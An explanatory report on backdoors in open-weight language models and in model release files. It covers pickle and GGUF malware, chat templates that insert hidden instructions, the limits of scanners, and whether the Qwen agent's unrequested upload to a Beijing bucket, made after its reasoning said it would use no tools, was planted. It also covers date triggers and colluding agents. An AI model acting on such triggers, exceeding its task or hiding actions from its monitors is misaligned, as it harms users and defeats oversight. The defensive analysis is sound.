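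For backdoors that made answers negative, pruning half the model lowered the success rate from 46% to about 26% and did about as much damage to the model's general knowledge. After 90% was pruned, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, but the backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%.

Targeted latent adversarial training is a more promising approach. It disturbs a model's activations to bring out a particular bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. Matsuoka recounts that it improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Trainers don't need to find the trigger because the method works on the activations directly, but they do have to choose which behaviour to train against.

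Undoing the suspicious changes may not remove a backdoor either. Khilar restored every weight the detection method had examined to its original value, but the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The method had found a sign of the trigger, but the backdoor's mechanism also existed elsewhere in the network. Of the fixes Khilar tried, only an edit built from the recovered trigger token removed the backdoor.

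## What else in a model release has to be checked besides the weights?

An auditor also has to check the configuration file, the tokenizer, the chat template and any program code, because even a scanner that found every backdoor in the weights would not examine them. With some releases, just opening the weight file can run commands on the user's computer. People can read most of the parts other than the weights, so an auditor can check them much more thoroughly. Researchers have caught real attackers using these parts.

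### Weight files

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the formats for storing weights into two groups. Data-based formats hold numbers and descriptions in a fixed layout, while code-based formats hold instructions that the user's computer runs to rebuild the model when it opens the file.

Pickle, a widely used code-based format, is the standard way to save objects in Python. The instructions in a pickle file can call almost any Python function, including one that runs system commands. A malicious file can therefore take over a computer before the model has processed any text. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes files on Hugging Face that ran system commands when someone loaded them. *Pickleball* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all the malicious models researchers had discovered on Hugging Face by 2025 used pickle.

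In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories (model folders) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* found them in 9.3% of the repositories it studied, which were all popular ones created between July 2025 and June 2026. Newer releases seem to use pickle less, but many older ones remain in circulation. One recent pickle file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

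The main alternative is safetensors, a data-based format that holds little more than the weights. Kellas and colleagues note that it is considered secure after independent audits. GGUF, another data-based format, is popular for running models on personal computers. It packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file.

Neither GGUF nor safetensors files run code when opened, but they can still carry it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that programs that load GGUF files ignore anything after the last block of weights, so an attacker can append other data there. Safetensors loaders reject files with extra data. In 2021, other researchers hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights, which no file format can prevent. In both cases, the hidden program does nothing until something else extracts and starts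 it. If the weights contain the Alder backdoor, it works the same way in any format.

### Scanning for malicious files

Hugging Face checks uploads with its own scanner and one from the security company Protect AI. By April 2025, Protect AI's scanner had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models, according to the company's *4M Models Scanned*. Many of these warnings may concern harmless files, because legitimate models can call the same Python functions as malicious ones.

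Qin, Li and colleagues found that Hugging Face had labelled 21 of 8,859 recent pickle files "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". All 21 were apparently in the researchers' set of 706 harmless files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses to scan pickle files, wrongly flagged 177 of the 706.

*Beyond F1*, a study at eBay by Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), tested three scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless kinds of file the researchers made themselves.

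| Scanner | Malicious detected | Harmless wrongly flagged | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |

Every result ModelScan returned was correct, but it returned none for half the files, including 48 malicious ones. A user who treated "no threat reported" as a pass would have opened all 48. The other two scanners flagged almost every harmless file that used custom instructions. Those warnings are defensible because such instructions could run code, but the user still has to work out which warnings matter.

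*DITTO* introduces a scanner that works out what a file's instructions would do instead of just checking which functions they name. It caught all 92 malicious files in a test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The researchers built both the scanner and the test set, so the scanner might do worse in an independent test.

A restricted loader refuses to call any function outside a short approved list, so it doesn't need to determine whether a file is malicious. PyTorch, the most common software for building models, now uses one by default, but when Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 contained a model that the loader rejected. For weight files, using a format that stores only data protects against code execution better than scanning does.

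### Custom code and configuration

Some models have a design that standard software doesn't support, so their developers include Python code to run them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The code runs only if the user turns on a setting, and Moonshot AI's instructions for Kimi K3 turn it on. The code then has the same access to the computer as the user's other Python programs. In online discussions, some developers thought the setting only let the software read a description of the model.

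The configuration file also has to be checked, because it can specify which Python files to load. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an account offering a fake Llama model whose configuration file loaded code that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the release. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's credentials. The account later uploaded a second model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

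Ordinary code review works well on the code in a model release, because a programmer can read the files and follow what they do. The review also has to cover any packages the code imports.

Automated tools are less reliable. When Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure Python, it reported problems in 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings were about routine sanity checks in the code. A search for known malware patterns matched 2,562 repositories, mostly because of a rule that recognises a 3D graphics format. Four scanners of the kind used on uploaded models found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads, but they mainly examine weight files.

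Of the five model libraries in the study, only Hugging Face had comprehensive automated scanning of uploads as of October 2025. OpenMMLab, which has 16 repositories, relies on human reviewers. None of the five isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer.

### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is usually a table that pairs fragments of text with numbers, plus rules for splitting text. Some releases supply the tokenizer as Python code, which needs the same review as any other custom code. The table can't run commands, but everything the model receives and produces goes through it. Changing an entry could give the model a different word from the one the user typed, or show the user a different word from the one the model produced.

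An altered table is still valid data, so a malware scanner would have nothing to flag. Comparing the table with the original developer's copy would reveal the change, provided that copy is sound.

### Chat templates

The chat template assembles the text the model receives, so it could add a hidden instruction to recommend Alder kettles whenever a message contains "periwinkle". The user would see the same behaviour as with a backdoor in the weights, even though the weights would be clean.

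*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) warned about altered chat templates in GGUF files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) then reported tests of such templates on 18 models. One template instructed the model to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the user's message contained a particular ordinary phrase. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and hardly changed when it was absent. The attack worked about equally well in four programs that people use to run models.

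In a standard test of agents, altered templates made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of attempts. A third model did so in only 19%, largely because it focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while still reasoning. Most defences against prompt injection made little difference, because they guard against instructions in documents or tool descriptions, while the template inserts its text among the system's own instructions. One defence cut a model's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every normal task.

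When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the scans raised no warning. The templates contained only ordinary text and logic, with no malware. The researchers informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

Someone reading the template has a much better chance of finding a backdoor than someone examining weights. The alteration takes fewer than ten lines, though some templates run to hundreds. The 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to read them all.

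Automatically comparing a template with the developer's official one is quicker, but it also flags the many legitimate changes that companies make. Fogel and colleagues suggest searching for suspicious combinations of logic instead, but acknowledge that an attacker could disguise them. A human reader might find the disguise itself suspicious, since a formatting script has little reason to contain scrambled text.

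Düzgün found altered templates in real use on 26 November 2026. A scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times, though some people may have downloaded a model more than once. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that about 226,000 of the repositories held GGUF files. That is roughly one malicious model per 45,000 GGUF repositories, although a scan can count only the kinds of attack it looks for.

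Two of the five contained a hidden program, stored after the weights, for remotely controlling Windows computers. Their templates made the model start every answer with a command that would launch the program if the user ran it. The other three targeted coding agents. Their templates could insert a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün's own tool can remove the templates and the hidden program without changing the weights.

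### Later versions and quantised copies

The attacker uploaded the two Windows models on 22 and 24 November but did not add the malicious instructions to their templates until the 26th. Anyone who read the templates on the 25th would have found nothing wrong, and could have downloaded the altered version a day later. An approval therefore has to specify an exact version. Even then, custom code can bring in files that have changed since the approval if it downloads them without specifying a version. Bandit flagged such downloads 3,803 times in the Hugging Face code.

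Copies also spread beyond the library where someone first finds a problem. Faisal reports that after Hugging Face disabled the five models, a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models.

Many users run a quantised copy, which stores each weight at lower precision to save memory. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes with 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes with 4 bits. In a simple version of the method, software chooses a step size *s* for a group of weights and stores each weight *w* as a whole number *q*:

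*q* = *w*/*s*, rounded to the nearest whole number

The model then uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.0173 becomes 0.02. Four bits allow only 16 different values of *q*, so the rounding can be coarse.

Most of these errors have little effect individually, but together they can change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. A quantised copy can refuse a request that the original would have answered, or the reverse. Rounding might also weaken a backdoor or bring out a behaviour that was absent at full precision, so if the original passes a test, that doesn't show that the copy would pass too.

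Fogel and colleagues note that the original developers typically publish full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantised GGUF files that people run. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, list conversion between formats as one of the points where someone can add a backdoor. Subtracting the original weights is less informative for a quantised file, because quantisation adds a rounding error to almost every weight, and a small planted change could go unnoticed among those errors.

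However, rounding is much easier to repeat than training. If the publisher states which software and settings it used, an auditor can often quantise the official weights the same way and check whether the result matches.

### Hashes and signatures

Users can tell whether two copies of a file are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short strings of fixed length computed from the files. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a downloaded file's hash matches the one an auditor recorded, the user has the file the auditor examined.

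A hash on a download page doesn't show who made the file, because an attacker who replaces the file may be able to replace the hash too. A digital signature on the hash shows that the holder of the developer's secret key signed that exact file.

A model with a valid signature can still be harmful. The kettle model's signature would be valid if the company that trained it had planted the Alder backdoor, if an employee had planted it without the company's knowledge, or if someone had stolen the signing key. Hugging Face's "verified" badges similarly confirm an organisation's identity, not the safety of its models.

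Hashes and signatures cover only the files they were computed from. A signature on a safetensors file does not cover a chat template stored separately, but a signature on a whole GGUF file includes the template. A quantised copy has a different hash from the original, so the developer's signature on the original does not verify the copy.

Many users have no signature or record of how a model was made to check. Verma and Patel report that developers rarely sign models, and that existing signatures don't always cover the weights or the software they depend on. Fogel and colleagues found that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of how the files were made.

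### The same file on different hardware

Identical weight files can behave differently on different machines. In *Weight2Shell* (November 2026), researchers at the security company CertiK ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same specially prepared open-weight model on two machines and typed the same greeting each time. Codex replied politely when the model ran on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, but opened the Calculator app when it ran on a Mac. The weight files had matching SHA-256 hashes, and Codex had permission to run commands in both cases.

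An auditor who tested this model only on the A100 would have seen a harmless reply, and Mac users who checked the hash would have confirmed that they had the approved file. CertiK therefore advises auditing a model where it will run. An open-weight model could run on many combinations of chips and software, including some that did not exist when the auditor tested it.

CertiK built the model to show that this was possible, and it is not evidence that any public release behaves this way. But when a scanner has to run the model, as Microsoft's does, a clean result on one machine may not hold on another. Methods that only read the weight files would give the same result on every machine, but they would still have to recognise the planted change.

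## When a downloaded model misbehaves, can anyone tell a backdoor from a fault?

No audit catches everything, so some suspicions arise only after people start using a model. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Outside researchers had the weights and a record of what the model did, but could not establish whether someone had planted the behaviour.

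### The upload attempt

According to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), Alibaba released the model on Hugging Face on 24 August 2026, and users had downloaded it more than three million times by late October. Cohere was testing it as an agent on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of tasks that security analysts do. The task was to write a rule to detect a common kind of attack, in which an intruder downloads a script with curl, a standard file-transfer command, and then runs it.

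As Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* and the press coverage describe it, the model did not write the rule. It took these steps instead:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
3. It read the settings the machine uses to look up internet addresses.
4. It issued a curl command to upload a short test string to a bucket, a named storage area, on Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing.

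The request failed because Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no internet connection. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the test string contained nothing the model had learned in the first three steps.

Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, which suggests that the model was confused, even though its behavior looks like deception. Either way, anyone monitoring the agent by reading its reasoning would have had no warning.

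Cohere put the rate at less than one call in 100,000. A service whose agents take ten million steps a week could therefore see up to 100 such calls. A company that tried the model on 10,000 calls before approving it would have had at most a 10% chance of seeing even one.

This rate is an average over all of Cohere's tests. The rate for this particular task could be much higher, and nobody has published it. Cohere ran the same prompt again and got a correct detection rule, but one clean run proves little. If the model misbehaved on half of all attempts at this task, a re-run would come out clean half the time. By the rule of three, Cohere would need 300 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the task's rate is below 1 in 100.

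### A rival's report and no reply from Alibaba

Cohere has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI" and competes with Qwen (AsiaOne, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). The post that reported the incident also called on governments to set requirements for where models come from.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or left over from training. Its co-founder Nick Frosst went further than the published evidence when he said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", because the incident involved only one model (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

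After criticism from other developers, Cohere released a record of the run, the exact tokens and a script for repeating part of the test. It did not publish results for other models under the same conditions. If OpenAI's gpt-oss or one of Cohere's own models also made an unrequested upload about once in 100,000 calls, the Qwen result would look like a general weakness of agents.

Alibaba was not available for comment when Reuters asked outside business hours, and it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, according to Cornelißen. No public reply is known. Alibaba can search the training data for the bucket's name and check who, if anyone, owned the bucket, so a detailed answer could settle more than further outside tests.

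### Four claims in one headline

The statement that a Chinese model "tried to send data home" combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, separates them into initiation, destination, transmission and intent.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model began the action | A complete record of the run, and fresh runs of the same task from the beginning |
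| It chose a particular destination | Many runs that produce the same address without being given any part of it |
| Data left the machine | Network logs, or records from the server that received the data |
| Someone intended it | Planted training examples, internal messages, a witness, or records showing who set up the collection point |

Cohere's record supports the claim that the model began the action, but an investigator would still have to rule out other sources of the command, such as an instruction hidden in a file the model read, an altered chat template or a mistake in the wrapper. Nobody has reported finding another source.

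The critics Franzen quotes mostly accept that the model issued the command, but dispute that it was unrelated to the task. People who write detection rules often run a harmless version of an attack to see what it leaves in the logs. One security practitioner called the behaviour unnecessary and potentially unsafe, but not necessarily malicious. Franzen replies that the assignment asked for a rule, and that an upload is different from downloading a script and running it. This is a good argument against the idea that the model was doing the job sensibly, but a weaker one against the idea that it made a mistake while testing the attack.

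To check whether the model chose a particular destination, Cohere gave it the start of its own recorded run and an unfinished command, then sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model wrote the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added to the command an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist, most often an Alibaba file service, rose from 0.5% to 23%.

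These changes are large for such a small edit to the command. They show how strongly the model responds to cues, but not how often it would contact such addresses unprompted.

The security company Check Point then replayed the moment of the upload 64 times, as described in its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes recounts that each replay started from the recorded text up to the end of the test string, and the model had to supply the destination. Across the replays, the model produced 52 different hosts, some invalid and some that looked like local network addresses.

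The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts. Since each host appeared at least once, none can have appeared in more than 13 replays, or about 20%. If someone had trained the model to send data to one server in this situation, the same address should have come up far more often. Invalid addresses would also be useless to anyone trying to collect data.

The replays do not measure how often the model starts an unrequested upload. Let *A* be the event that the model starts one and *D* the event that it picks the Beijing bucket. Then

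P(*A* and *D*) = P(*A*) × P(*D* given *A*)

Check Point's test concerns only the last term, because every replay begins after *A* has happened. The model could scatter its uploads over 52 hosts and start an upload in one of every ten runs of the task, or it could always choose the same host and start an upload in one of every million runs. Check Point acknowledges this limit. In another experiment, it started the replay earlier and found that swapping the order of two tool names changed how often the model wrote a curl network command, but that replay also began after the model had started using a tool. The script Cohere released has a similar limit, because it starts shortly before the address.

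When VentureBeat sent a request to the bucket after the report came out, Alibaba's cloud service replied that there was no such bucket. It may never have existed, or someone may have deleted it after Cohere's test.

No data left the machine, because the sandbox blocked the request. On a laptop with a normal connection, the request could have reached Alibaba's servers, but they would have stored nothing if the bucket didn't exist. A successful upload would have sent only the test string. The attempt is still worrying for anyone who runs agents, because a model that uploads a harmless string without being asked might upload something confidential another time.

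There is no direct evidence that anyone intended the behaviour. The main innocent explanation is that Alibaba trained the model as an agent on machines connected to its own cloud, where many tasks normally involved uploading files to buckets, and that the model occasionally repeats this behaviour. *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (Owen, 2026) reports that the security company Zenity Labs believes the behaviour is a harmless leftover from training. Cohere lists this explanation as one of two possibilities.

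Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the two explanations:

odds of a plant after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if planted) / P(evidence if a fault)

The Beijing address attracted the most attention, but it does little to distinguish a backdoor from a fault. A backdoor planted by Alibaba might well contact Alibaba's cloud, and so might a faulty model trained there. The AI developer Eugene Cheah made this point by asking whether a future Cohere model that pointed to Cohere's training environment would deserve the same suspicion. The harmless test string, the scattered destinations and the apparently missing bucket all fit a fault better than a plan to collect data.

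The clean re-run does little to rule out a backdoor, because one that works on 7% of tries, like some of those Zhan and colleagues tested, would not show up in a single re-run 93% of the time. The published evidence suggests that a fault is more likely, but nobody has ruled out a backdoor.

Stronger signs of intent would include a specific condition that reliably sets off the upload, a payload containing the user's data, or a working collection point under the developer's control. Even these could be disputed, because a company could describe the upload as a diagnostic feature. An employee or a supplier of training data could also have planted the behaviour without Alibaba's knowledge, and even a sincere denial from Alibaba would not rule that out.

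### DeepSeek's less secure code

An earlier case looks more like a backdoor from the outside. In November 2025, the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when the prompt contained terms politically sensitive in China. Without such terms, 19% of its answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused the difference.

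The rates in this case are high enough to measure. About 400 runs of each kind of prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 19% and 27.2% at the usual significance level. Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the comparison. It would be much harder to do this for an event that occurs less than once in 100,000 calls.

The behaviour also looks like a backdoor, since particular words in the prompt lead to worse code and the user sees no sign of it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to show almost the same pattern, with the year as the trigger.

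CrowdStrike nevertheless thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold official values, and training the model to follow them may have taught it to associate certain topics with something bad. That association could then have affected its code, as an unintended side effect of training it to react to sensitive terms. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow behaviour changes a model's conduct in unrelated areas.

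CrowdStrike offered this as a hypothesis, and outsiders have no good way to test it. They would need DeepSeek's training data, or a second version of the model trained without the political material. Measuring the difference carefully would not be enough to establish its cause.

According to Owen, the consulting firm Booz Allen similarly found that three of the four Chinese coding models it studied wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a government, though it noted that there was no proof of intent. That result fits Rescorla's example of a model that writes insecure code only for particular organisations. It could also come from the training data, if code written for governments tends to be older or worse than other code.

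### When the suspect is ordinary software

China's July 2026 allegation about Claude Code, a coding agent made by the US company Anthropic, could be checked more directly because it concerned the program that runs on the user's computer. Specialists can read such a program, even if the developer has compressed the code in a way that slows them down.

If someone claims that a program like this improperly collects or sends information, an investigator can obtain the exact version and look for the instructions that do it. The code shows what triggers them, which data they read and which address they send it to. The investigator can then run the program and record its network traffic to see whether the data leaves the machine. Both sides in a dispute can point to the same lines, and a neutral expert can repeat the check and get the same result.

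Three of the four claims in the Qwen case would be fairly easy to settle this way. Intent would still be open to dispute, since code that reports a user's location could serve surveillance, billing or compliance with export rules. But an investigator would have more evidence of intent than weights provide. A company's version history records who added a line of code and when. A condition that singles out certain users is also hard to write by accident, whereas a model can learn one from its training data without anyone noticing.

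Reading the program would not settle questions about the Claude models behind it, because they run on Anthropic's servers and outsiders can't inspect their weights.

### Has anyone confirmed a planted backdoor?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a planted, harmful backdoor in the weights of any major developer's open-weight release. Developers do sometimes plant harmless triggers in their own models to identify copies of them.

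The altered chat templates that Düzgün found and the fake Llama model that JFrog found were real, deliberate attacks. They came from little-known accounts and worked through templates or program code. Investigators could confirm the attacks because they could read the hostile instructions.

How much comfort to take from this depends on how likely investigators would have been to confirm a backdoor if there were one. Let *q* be the chance that a release has a planted backdoor, and *c* the chance that somebody would have confirmed it by now. If nobody has, the chance becomes

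*q*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *qc*)

Suppose *q* is 1%. If *c* is 90%, the absence of a confirmed case lowers the chance to 0.1%. If *c* is 5%, the chance falls only to 0.95%.

*c* would be fairly high for a backdoor that often did obvious damage in normal use, because millions of people run these models and many of them would notice and complain. The lack of any such case is therefore reasonable evidence that popular releases do not contain crude backdoors with common triggers. *c* is probably low for a backdoor with a rare trigger and a subtle effect, because testers and existing scanners could both easily miss it.

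Confirming a backdoor also requires showing that someone planted it. Researchers could find a trigger in a major model and reproduce its effect thousands of times without being able to show this. Such a case would be recorded as a suspected fault, as the DeepSeek finding has been. The count of confirmed backdoors could therefore stay at zero even if someone planted a few of the faults already on record.

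A developer who plants a backdoor in an open-weight release takes a lasting risk, because researchers can keep testing downloaded copies with new detection methods. That risk may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it would do less to deter an intruder or an employee who expects someone else to be blamed.

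## How could separately run agents come under one party's control?

There is no publicly known case of one party directing other people's agents through a backdoor in the weights of a model they share. The concern rests on an argument about what could happen, which has five premises:

1. Many agents depend on the same component, such as a model, a software package, a hosted service or a chip.
2. One party can hide behaviour in that component.
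3. A signal can reach the agents and set off the behaviour.
4. The agents have the permissions to do what that party wants.
5. Their owners do not notice in time to stop them.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). But most of the premises are matters of degree, so it is more useful to ask how many agents could still come under one party's control after accounting for each one.

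### What counts as control

One party controls a group of agents if it can decide what they do, in advance or at the time, without their owners' agreement. Agents can behave alike or act together even when nobody controls them.

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire from the same pool of applicants, where each firm ranks them using either its own staff or an algorithm available to every firm. The firms can make worse hires overall if they all use the algorithm, even when it is more accurate than any one firm's staff. If the algorithm underrates a good applicant, every firm makes that mistake, whereas separate staffs would make different ones.

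Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), measured this kind of failure by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject 0.1% of qualified applicants. If they use identical models, all three reject 10%, a hundred times as many. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made such failures more common. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

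A shared fault could make a thousand purchasing agents order the wrong kettle on the same morning. This could look like an attack even though nobody chose the error, and someone who discovered the fault might be able to exploit it.

Agents can also coordinate without a controller. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes agents with their own goals that might collude by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. An overseer who examined each agent separately might find nothing wrong. Colluding agents need a way to communicate, but copies of a model with the same trigger can act together without communicating. The two problems can overlap, as in Schroeder de Witt's example of two backdoored agents that secretly coordinate over a public message board to deceive a user.

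Criminals already use AI agents to run ordinary botnets, which does not require taking over other people's agents. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to manage eight infected computers at a dental clinic in March and April 2026. The agent produced 89% of the text in the logs. It refused to build a program that would spread by itself, but it did most of the technical work of running the botnet. AI made the botnet easier to run, but the infected computers were running conventional malware and the agent was following its own user's instructions.

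### How many agents share a model?

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, according to Hugging Face (2026). This share combines the models of many competing companies, although it is often taken as a sign of dependence on China. A single party, such as the Chinese government, could control the whole share only if it could make all of those companies plant backdoors and keep them secret.

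Shares for individual model families are more relevant. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and counted 942.1 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and 476.0 million of Meta's Llama models. It gives the total for all the models as 2.04 billion in one place and over 3 billion in another, so Qwen's share could be either 46% or at most 31%.

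| Measure | Leader | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, year before March 2026 | Chinese developers | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | Qwen | about 30% to 46% | Lambert and Brand |
| New fine-tuned and adapted models, February 2026 | Qwen | 69% | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by the most-used open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31% | Lambert and Brand |

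OpenRouter passes users' requests to models from many developers, so its figures reflect actual use more closely than download counts do. Xiaomi came second on OpenRouter with 27%, and Qwen was not among the top two. Lambert and Brand say that usage data generally agree with download counts, which is true of the shift from American to Chinese models but less true of which model family leads.

Downloads are a poor guide to the number of agents. Automated software tests may download the same model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and run thousands of agents on it. Download counts also depend heavily on the method. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), cites about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in 2026. That is more than twice what Lambert and Brand counted since 2023, although they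 tracked only selected models and removed unusual spikes from their earlier data.

Most downloads are also of models too small to make capable agents. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on the platform's summer figures. Hugging Face says models with hundreds of millions of parameters support search, tagging and document processing.

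A family also consists of many models. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Alibaba could in principle put the same backdoor in all of them, but an intruder or a disloyal employee might reach only one. Hugging Face's 200 most-downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of downloads, an average of about 0.25% each. The share of agents one party could reach therefore depends a great deal on who that party is.

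Users may depend on a model without knowing it. By late 2026 developers had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an article about Hugging Face's autumn figures. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. A company that bought only from American suppliers could still be running weights that a Chinese developer trained.

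### Would one backdoor work in many different agents?

Laboratory experiments show that a developer, or someone who republishes an altered copy, can hide behaviour in a model. That behaviour can give one party control of many agents only if it still works after their owners customise them. One company may fine-tune the model, another may run a quantised copy, and each may use its own wrapper, instructions and tools. Whoever planted the backdoor can't test it in those private setups.

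The experiments described earlier suggest this matters a great deal. Clean training cut the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors from 100% to between 7% and 76%. The altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested worked much better on some models than on others. Syros and colleagues had more consistent success with coding agents.

Coding agents may be easier targets because most can run commands, and the same command works on many machines. An order for a kettle, by contrast, would depend on the format of each company's purchasing system, so a backdoor trained on one format might fail on another.

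These differences make it unlikely that every copy of a backdoored model would act in the same way at once, but whoever planted the backdoor may need only some of the agents to act. If a million agents ran the model and had the access the behaviour required, 70,000 of them would act even at a 7% success rate.

### How would a signal reach the agents?

The operator of a hosted model can change it on its own servers for every customer at once, as OpenAI did openly with GPT-4o, so it doesn't need a hidden trigger. Someone who plants a backdoor in an open-weight model can't do this after release, so they have to build in a way for the copies to receive a signal.

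The signal could be text that the agents read while working. But an agent that reads only a company's internal calendar will probably never see it, and text that thousands of agents read would be visible to many people. Anyone who discovers the signal could also use it, unless producing it requires a secret key.

*Sleeper Cell*, a preprint from March 2026, showed that a date can trigger a backdoor. Agents often receive the current date from their wrapper or the computer they run on, so copies with different owners could begin the same behaviour on the same day without receiving a message. Defenders stopped the Waledac botnet by blocking its command channel, but they could not stop these agents that way.

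A date trigger gives its planter much less control than a botnet operator has. Botnet operators can issue new commands, see which machines respond and change their plans. The planter has to fix both the day and the behaviour before release, and can't call it off if circumstances change. Copies that don't receive the correct date won't act on schedule.

The planter also has to guess how long people will keep using the model. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and usually peaks soon after release. Companies may keep running a model long after public interest fades, so its working life is probably longer than that. Still, a trigger date set too early would miss many users who had not yet adopted the model, and one set too late would miss many who had already replaced it.

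Dates are also easier to test than phrases. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so an auditor could try every date in that period with 100 different tasks in 365,000 runs. The test would miss a trigger that required something besides the date, and the auditor would still have to recognise any triggered behaviour as suspicious.

### Do the agents have enough access?

An agent can act only through the tools its owner has given it. A backdoor that makes the model order Alder kettles has no effect on an agent without a purchasing account. There seems to be no public count of agents that can spend money, run commands or change important records. Hugging Face says more than 30% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue have verified accounts on its platform, but a company can have an account without running any agents.

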